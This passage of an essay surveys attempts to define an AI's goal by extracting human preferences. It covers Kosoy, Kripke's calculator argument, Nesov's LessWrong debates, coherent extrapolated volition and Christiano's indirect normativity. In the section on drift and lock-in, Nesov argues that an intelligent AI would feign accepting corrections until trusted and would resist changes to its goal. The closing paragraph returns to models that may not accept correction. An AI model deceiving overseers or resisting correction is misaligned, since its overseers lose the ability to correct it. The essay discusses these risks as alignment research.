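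Simplicity can still decide questions that people care about. Suppose a man gives little to the poor, gives it in public, and picks ineffective charities. He may want to help them but be stingy, vain and badly informed, or he may only want people to think that he cares. The second, more cynical explanation is shorter and fits his behavior equally well. The critic of Armstrong and Mindermann who raised a case like this was inclined to accept it. But the man might be ashamed to see his giving described this way and resolve to do better, and a machine that pursued only his reputation would then have extracted the wrong goal. The decisions he would make after seeing that description are also evidence of what he prefers, so the answer depends on which hypothetical decisions we include.

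In its original form, Kosoy's method looks only at behaviour, because it uses only the agent's policy. A later version also uses the source code, mainly to locate the agent in the universe. It also counts the agent's use of any outside computer as behaviour, so a policy can include something like the agent's conscious thoughts. This partly addresses Nesov's suspicion that internal workings matter, but the method could still assign the same utility function to two programs that reach the same policy by different hidden calculations.

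Kosoy expected the utility function to be somewhat ambiguous for any imperfect agent, and proposed to settle it arbitrarily or by caution. The later version has a more awkward problem. It rests on Kosoy and Appel's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, a theory of how agents can reason about a universe that contains them. The theory allows only utility functions under which running more computations never makes the universe worse. The destruction of everything is therefore always the worst possible outcome, although people can easily imagine worse ones. Kosoy called this the strongest objection to the theory. According to a note added later, there seem to be interesting ways around it.

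### Which program a machine is running

Ku and Kosoy both assume that there is a fact about which program a brain runs. Saul Kripke argued that the physical facts alone do not determine which program even a pocket calculator runs. *Kripke on Functionalism* (Burgess, 2016) sets out the argument from a lecture Kripke gave in 1984.

*Nultiplication* gives the ordinary product for numbers below some enormous N, and zero otherwise. If N is larger than the number of particles in the visible universe, nobody will ever enter a calculation for which multiplication and nultiplication give different answers. We want to say that a calculator multiplies because it would also give the right product for larger numbers if it had enough memory and never broke down. But we can't call anything a machine does a breakdown until we know what it is supposed to compute. A machine that returns zero for numbers above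 N has failed if it is supposed to multiply, but works perfectly if it is supposed to nultiply.

Buechner (2011), in *Not Even Computing Machines Can Follow Rules*, describes this as a circle. We can't tell which function a machine computes unless we ignore its faults, and we can't tell what counts as a fault unless we know which function it computes. Preference extraction is circular in the same way, because we can't tell what an agent prefers unless we ignore its mistakes, and we can't tell what counts as a mistake unless we know what it prefers. For a calculator, we can escape the circle by asking what its designers intended, but nobody designed the human brain to run a particular program.

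Stabler (1987) disputed the argument in *Kripke on functionalism and automata*, holding that a small and natural addition to the standard account of physical computation avoids the circle. David Chalmers argued in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* that a physical system must meet very strong constraints to run a given program, so not every system counts as running every program. These constraints greatly reduce the number of programs a system could be running. But Kripke needs only two programs that differ where the machine would break down, and constraints on how the machine works when it is in order do not obviously determine which one it is running.

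Kosoy and Appel face a version of the same question, since their theory has to determine which computations the universe runs. They note that the answer seems at first to depend on what an observer knows, but suggest it may still be objective in some sense, because rational observers who understood one another might have to agree on it.

Kripke's argument has much less force for an AI, whose makers have the source code and can stipulate that the computer is meant to run it. A multiplying program has a different text from a nultiplying one, and if a damaged chip produces a wrong answer, the machine has malfunctioned by the standard of that text. *Does Kripke's Argument Against Functionalism Undermine the Standard View of What Computers Are?* extends the argument to ordinary computers and leaves open which users get to make such stipulations, though engineers rarely disagree about this in practice.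 Nobody has the program text for a person, so an extraction method has to infer the program from a brain that is always making small errors.

A form of the problem remains even when we can read the program. The mistyped thermostat runs its program exactly as written, and nothing in the program marks any number as the goal. Its programmer could tell us that the 20 was deliberate and the plus sign was a mistake, but a person has no programmer to ask.

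Nesov's comparison between preference and the meaning of a program leaves out the programming language. A program's text has a definite meaning because the designers of its language defined what each expression does. Nobody has defined a rule for deriving a preference from a program. Ku's and Kosoy's methods are candidates for such a rule. If we adopt one and make it precise, a program's text settles what the program prefers, even if nobody ever works it out. But the two methods could attribute different preferences to the same brain, and we can't choose between them from the text alone.

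## Whether specifying friendly goals needs this idea

Nesov wanted a rule for deriving a preference from a program because he saw no other reliable way to give a powerful machine human goals. He explained why in several threads, most fully under *The problem of pseudofriendliness*, a LessWrong post that equated friendliness with getting machines to understand imprecise instructions. His comments add up to an argument with five steps:

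1. Human values are too detailed for anyone to write down.
2. What people do can't replace a written list, because people make mistakes and face only a few of the situations that a powerful AI could bring about.
3. An AI has to share our goals, but neither the AI nor its designers have to understand them beforehand.
4. Human minds already contain something that determines those goals.
5. So the designers should pass that on to the AI and let it work out what it implies.

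LessWrong writers call the first step *complexity of value*. They usually add that value is fragile, meaning that a goal missing one important part could lead to a worthless future. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, imagined an AI that learns to make people smile and then covers the solar system with tiny smiling faces. Nesov found such arguments convincing and conjectured that preferences in general are detailed.

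Nesov put the third step provocatively, saying that a machine that shares our goals solves the theoretical problem even if it is only as clever as a cockroach. rwallace, his main opponent in the thread, objected that a cockroach can't share human goals because it has no machinery for understanding them. Nesov answered that people barely understand their own goals either. But people do have the machinery, and a machine that shares a goal without understanding it must at least contain a definition of the goal and be able to reason about it, which a cockroach can't do.

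Nesov summed up the fifth step as "be lazy!", meaning that designers should, wherever possible, leave to the AI any problem that people would want solved. But they would have to define the AI's goal themselves. In spring 2010 he insisted that nobody should build a Friendly AI without an exact and complete definition of preference, so that the only remaining uncertainty would be about what the definition implies.

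### Translating a program nobody understands

To show that designers could pass on a goal without understanding it, Nesov compared the task to translating a computer program from one language into another. Suppose the old language has two instructions, and a translator replaces each with an instruction in the new language:

| Old instruction | New instruction |
|---|---|
| `up` | add 1 to the number |
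| `double` | add the number to itself |

Each replacement has the same effect as the original on any number. So if the old and new programs start with the same number, they still have the same number after each instruction. Checking two instructions is enough to guarantee a correct translation of a program with a billion instructions, even if nobody knows what that program calculates.

rwallace replied that real translators don't work like this. Programmers have to test them on harder and harder programs, and a machine with human goals would be astronomically more complicated. Nesov blamed such failures on languages that nobody has specified properly. He is right about languages as simple as the one above, but nobody has specified the language of the brain, so a designer has no list of instructions to check.

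The comparison has another weakness, even if neuroscientists produce that list. A correct translation preserves everything a program does, including its mistakes, so a translation of the mistyped thermostat would still leave the cooling off at 30 degrees. Similarly, a perfect translation of a person would be an *upload*, a working copy of the person's mind on a computer, with all its confusions. Nesov told Dai that merely copying a human would be "pretty pointless". So the comparison shows that we can pass on a program we don't understand, but not that we can pass on what the program ought to do.

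### Drift and lock-in

Nesov thought the task was urgent because human goals may not last. He called an agent *autonomous* if it could develop until it significantly influenced the whole world, and *reflectively consistent* if it could also keep its preference from changing. In his view, humanity is autonomous but not reflectively consistent, since its goals may drift, or it may build a machine that has different goals and takes over.

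Goals can drift far without anyone intending it. If each generation lost 1 per cent of the original goals it still had, about 37 per cent would remain after 100 generations.

Some changes in people's values are improvements. A machine that had preserved the moral opinions of 1700 would have preserved slavery. Nesov could answer that such a machine would have fixed people's opinions about their preference instead of the preference itself. He wanted to hold the question fixed while the AI kept improving the answer, which he expected to take "the rest of eternity". This part of the argument depends on his idea, because anyone who thinks that people's values are just what they currently care about has to choose between freezing those values and letting them drift.

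rwallace thought that a fixed goal was the real danger. A machine that would never reconsider its goal and would commit any crime to achieve it could kill everyone because of a one-line mistake. rwallace proposed to develop an AI's goals and abilities together, in stages, so that by the time anyone trusted it to act in the world it would already have many built-in constraints. Nesov replied that a sufficiently intelligent AI would try to lock in whatever goal it had at the time. If it expected its makers to judge it by its behaviour, it would pretend that their corrections had worked until they gave it a free hand.

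Both of them described real dangers, but Nesov made his own proposal look more dangerous by adding that no experiment could show whether an AI had exactly the right preference. He said people don't know what their preference is and wouldn't recognise it if they saw it. Under his plan, the designers would have to get a permanent goal right without being able to check it.

rwallace also denied that anyone has a precise preference to preserve. People choose in circles, respect ethical limits on how they pursue their goals, and change their minds after new experiences and arguments, which they often seek out. Nesov asked whether it is good that people are inconsistent. By "preference" he meant the standard behind such judgements, so a person who would rather be consistent is already using it.

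rwallace answered that he did not want to become consistent in Nesov's sense. He would prefer that people not die, for example, but he would not forcibly stop someone who chose to. Nesov pointed out that a goal can include conditions, so an AI could protect everyone except those who choose to die. The same reply covers rwallace's concern about ethical methods, because a goal can also rank the ways of reaching an outcome. It does not cover his last point, that he has no single ranking of all outcomes and may be mistaken about some of his preferences. Nesov could accept the part about mistakes, but he simply assumed that there was a complete ranking to be mistaken about.

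### Writing the values by hand

Dai agreed that a full description of human preference would contain a great deal of information, but he did not think designers must therefore extract it automatically. They might do better to write down something simpler. He imagined someone with the full complexity of human values who would still give up every other goal to fill the universe with "orgasmium", the forum's word for matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible. An AI with one short goal could give that person what they wanted most. Dai asked how we know we are not like that person.

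The logic of this objection is sound. If a diner has opinions about a thousand dishes and likes oysters best, a waiter who knows only to bring oysters serves that diner as well as one who has memorised all thousand opinions, at least as long as the kitchen has oysters.

Nesov replied that extraction was the only way to succeed and know that we had succeeded. Checking whether a simplified goal was acceptable would require a better judge of morality than a human, and if we had one, we would not need the simplified goal. This is a good reason to distrust a short list of values, but it applies equally to an extraction method, which somebody also has to judge.

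### Errors that nobody would see

Dai raised this problem in another exchange, asking how anyone would know whether a subtle bug in the theory or the code had corrupted the extracted preference. A defender of extraction answered that there might be no explicit result to inspect. The designers would build a system that takes in a preference and acts on it, and they would have to understand it thoroughly, probably with the help of simple examples. They couldn't debug it on a human brain, because by the time they ran it on one, it might already be time to "let go".

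Dai wondered what a simple example would be, perhaps a hydrogen atom or a microbe. The defender said that an atom might be no simpler than a person, because scientists find more detail the closer they look, and that a better example would be something inside a closed world, such as a computer model that does not interact with anything outside it.

Tests like these could catch a reversed sign. A tester can write a small agent that wants to collect coins, then check whether the method identifies that preference. She knows the right answer because she wrote the agent, but nobody knows a human's preference in advance.

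A commenter with experience in software testing illustrated the difficulty in a different thread. Suppose an AI scans a man's brain and reports that he really wants to kill his father and sleep with his mother, and he denies it. He can't tell whether the AI knows him better than he knows himself or has a bug. The commenter thought nobody should trust such scans over introspection without decades of experience. The reply was that designers must establish on theoretical grounds that the AI will be right, and use tests only to check the theory's assumptions. The commenter took this to mean that designers could program the AI to be a provably good scientist and let it study the brain itself, and thought this was a pretty good argument. But a good scientist could describe everything that happens in the man's brain and still need someone to specify which events count as his preference.

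### The regress

Dai's most basic objection was the regress described earlier, in which the AI simulates people who build another Friendly AI, and so on. The definition of its goal would then never refer to anything in the world, like a dictionary that defines "large" as "big" and "big" as "large". Dai called this "passing the recursive buck".

Nesov answered that the AI would follow people's preference instead of imitating them. This removes the circle, but he had no method for getting the preference from the person. Anyone who tries to get it by asking what people would do risks the regress.

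Nesov moved in that direction some months after May 2010. He wrote that he had long assumed everything people care about could be summarised as a single thing, "preference", which an AI could optimise. He now thought that the whole agent can judge any explicit rule it follows, including its stated preference and even its logic. For example, an AI might be able to adopt a faster method of proof that would help it make better decisions but had a tiny chance of being inconsistent. It should refuse the method if it cared only about correct proofs, but should probably accept it if it cared about the decisions.

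Nesov concluded that nobody can extract a preference exactly, and that a Friendly AI would be a *heuristic*, an imperfect method that does the right thing more reliably than people do but remains open to moral criticism. One commenter objected that a human mind is a finite computer, so a person with a complete description of it would know what they care about, apart from whatever they had not yet worked out. Nesov replied that this already assumes the person cares about logic. Another commenter thought Nesov was just describing the situation everyone is already in, and that the best anyone could hope for was something like a group of uploads improving themselves as well as they could. Nesov said efficient algorithms might work out the result without running the uploads.

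The new view is more plausible, but it gives up the exact and complete definition that Nesov demanded in the spring. If designers can manage without such a definition, they may also not need the claim that a person's program determines exactly one preference.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky had described a goal of this more modest kind in 2004. He imagines that Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would not really help him, because in one sense he wants box B. Yudkowsky calls what Fred wants in this sense his *volition*. An AI would work out people's volitions by starting from their brains and calculating what they would want if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up further together. It would then act where the results agree, and this agreement makes the volition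 *coherent*.

Like Nesov's preference, a volition can differ from anything a person chooses or says. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and says he is doing it because Steve hurts people. An AI looks into Fred's mind and finds that he actually hates Steve, that he believes hatred never justifies killing, and that he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. Yudkowsky would not count the killing as part of Fred's volition, because Fred would be horrified by the decision if he hated Steve less.

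But Yudkowsky did not assume that every question about a volition has a settled answer. He proposed three measures of how far an AI should trust an extrapolation:

- *Spread* is high when a person could end up wanting different things, whether because of chance, missing information or calculations that are too hard.
- *Muddle* is high when the wishes contradict themselves, as when someone would not want a banana if given one but would complain if not given one.
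- *Distance* measures how hard it would be to explain the volition to the person as they are now.

Nesov held in 2010 that uncertainty about a preference could only be logical, because the agent's program determines the preference. Yudkowsky thinks part of the spread (unpredictability) in what people would want may come from decisions they have not made yet, in which case the AI should leave their options open and wait. If spread and muddle (inconsistency) together grow too large, he thinks the AI should call a programmer or shut down instead of guessing.

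Yudkowsky also made it easier for a volition to prevent something than to bring it about. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that our very distant future selves will place enormous value on cheesecake, for reasons nobody today could understand. That may not justify filling people's lives with cheesecake, but it probably justifies stopping anyone from destroying the cheesecakes we have.

These precautions partly address rwallace's worry about locking in a mistake, and the procedure can also rewrite or replace itself if people's volitions call for it. In a 2004 mailing-list message, Yudkowsky explained that humanity's volition would be the same function that makes decisions about the AI's code, rather than something outside the AI that it tries to satisfy. This resembles Nesov's later view, in which the whole agent can judge each of its parts.

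Yudkowsky did not say how to calculate any of this, and thought it hopeless to try with ordinary programming. LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* says he considered the proposal obsolete almost as soon as he published it. He thought he had confused a starting procedure for an AI with a description of a nice place to live.

### A person with an unlimited computer

*A formalization of indirect normativity* (Christiano, 2012) gave a much more precise definition. *Indirect normativity*, a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, means giving an AI a way of finding the right goal instead of the goal itself. Christiano claimed that, as far as he knew, his was the first precisely specified goal that would not obviously lead to terrible results if an AI pursued it without restrictions. He didn't think he had solved the problem of controlling AI.

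He defined the goal in terms of a hypothetical person. The definition starts with a search for a program that explains detailed recordings of someone's brain, which gives a model of that person. It then places the model in an imaginary environment with an unlimited computer, where the person can think for as long as necessary, create colleagues and simulate whole worlds. Eventually the process returns a number, and the AI tries to make that number as large as possible.

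The number can depend on what the AI does because the person could write a program that simulates universes, finds the AI in them and scores the results of its actions. Nesov had called this kind of object a preference in autumn 2010, meaning a fixed definition of utility whose value depends on the agent's decision. Nesov had not specified the definition, and Christiano proposed one.

The proposal also addresses Dai's regress. The people in the definition could still pass the work on to another AI, but they have unlimited time and computing power, so they should eventually be able to finish it. This assumes that someone could one day specify the values that are too complicated for us to write down now.

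The three approaches differ most on what fixes the goal:

| | Nesov in spring 2010 | Yudkowsky | Christiano |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | an agent's program | the minds of all humanity | a model of one person's brain |
| What fixes the goal | what the program implies | where people's extrapolated wishes agree | the number the imaginary process returns |
| If different lines of reflection would disagree | at most one can be correct | the AI waits or does less | the one in the definition counts |

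Christiano's goal can be definite even if the person has no unique preference. If the order in which they hear 20 arguments would affect their conclusion, the definition uses the order that occurs in the imaginary environment. The AI therefore has only one goal, although another order might have led to a different one.

Christiano summarised the idea for LessWrong in *Formalizing value extrapolation*. In the discussion of the post, some readers worried that the AI would use up the universe's resources running the simulation. Others answered that the AI only has to reason about the likely result, much as we can guess what we will think tomorrow without living through the day.

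One critic showed how badly this could fail. A cryptographic *hash* is a short string computed from a file, from which nobody can in practice recover the file. Suppose the designers give the AI only a hash of the brain recordings, and the definition begins by trying every possible file until one matches. If only one file matches, the definition determines the same goal as before. We could still say that torture is probably bad under that goal, because we know the recordings came from a human. The AI couldn't work that out from the definition unless it could break the hash.

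This example also counts against Nesov's argument. A program may determine a preference completely and still give an AI no practical guidance, however good the AI is at logic. Christiano answered that the AI could use people's own models of one another, or ask them. The critic doubted that the AI could know what to ask, or that we could answer, since nobody can define "torture" formally. Christiano later said that a basic concern about the 2012 version was whether the AI could reason about such an abstract definition. A newer version defines utility through the answers to questions about people who live in the real world under the AI's protection. A capable AI should find these questions easier.

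The imaginary person's values might also change. One reader suggested that someone shut away with a moral question for the rest of their life might give the wrong answer out of spite. Christiano replied that this person could create company and pleasant surroundings, but would soon realise that they existed only in a hypothetical situation. He admitted that in their place he would change his mind about how much hypothetical people matter. The person might then ask the AI to benefit them instead of us.

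In a later discussion of indirect normativity, a commenter argued that the result of such a process can't be what we mean by human values, because we can already describe ways for the process to go wrong. The commenter is right, and the objection would defeat Christiano's proposal if he were claiming that the process reveals what people really prefer. But he needs only a process that people have good reason to trust, much as a defendant can accept a jury without believing that its verdicts are true by definition.

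*Extrapolating values without outsourcing* objects that Christiano leaves all the hard work to imaginary researchers. It argues that to build an AI friendly to the roundworm *C. elegans*, we would first study how the worm makes decisions and work out how to combine the interests of many worms. It argues that there is no fundamental reason to treat humans differently. Someone replied that researchers had a workable approach only to the indirect problem, and invited the critic to tell them if he found one to the direct problem. Kosoy and Ku have since proposed direct methods, but these depend on assumptions about charity or simplicity that are no easier to justify than trust in Christiano's imaginary person.

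### Who still works on this

A few researchers still want to define an AI's goal in advance. Kosoy's *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, a 2023 status report, presents PreDCA, the plan for an AI that infers and pursues its users' goals, under the new name Physicalist Superimitation. More recently, a commenter worried that Kosoy's group might use a related method, computational superimitation, to build a superintelligence. Kosoy confirmed that the group hopes to do so, but would first want a much more developed theory and extensive checks on its assumptions. This is close to Nesov's plan to understand the method before trusting it with a human mind.

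The research organisation Orthogonal followed Christiano's approach. Its main proposal, QACI, uses pieces of data that have a causal connection to a particular person, so that its designers don't have to define what anyone values. *Orthogonal's formal-goal alignment theory of change* accepts that this gives that person power. If the person actually wanted as many diamonds as possible, the AI would make diamonds.

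Dai now sees an earlier problem, which is finding the right way to reflect on values. In a recent discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, he wrote that solving it seems to need a breakthrough in *metaphilosophy*, the study of how to do philosophy, and that the answer would have to be convincing enough for everyone to end up agreeing with it. He also thinks that people adopt moral views partly to gain status and are reluctant to admit it, which makes their reflection harder to trust. Some researchers reject the idea of a fixed target. At a machine-ethics workshop in January 2026, one group argued that people construct their preferences over time, partly through using AI, so the task is to govern how those preferences form.

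The companies that build the most capable models rely mainly on other methods. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* describes the constitution Anthropic wrote for its Claude models. These written principles can guide a model only if it understands words such as "helpful" and "harmless". Models learn a lot about what such words mean from the human writing they train on. This weakens the first step of Nesov's argument, because designers can write "harmless" without listing everything that counts as harm. But Nesov also warned that a machine could understand what people want and not care, and a model's knowledge of English doesn't rule that out.

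Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, argues that developers can improve their safeguards step by step along with their models. If he is right, nobody has to specify a perfect goal in advance. Yudkowsky still fears there is not enough time. Correcting a model step by step also requires people to notice when its goals are wrong and the model to accept the correction. Nesov expected both to fail once an AI was intelligent enough.
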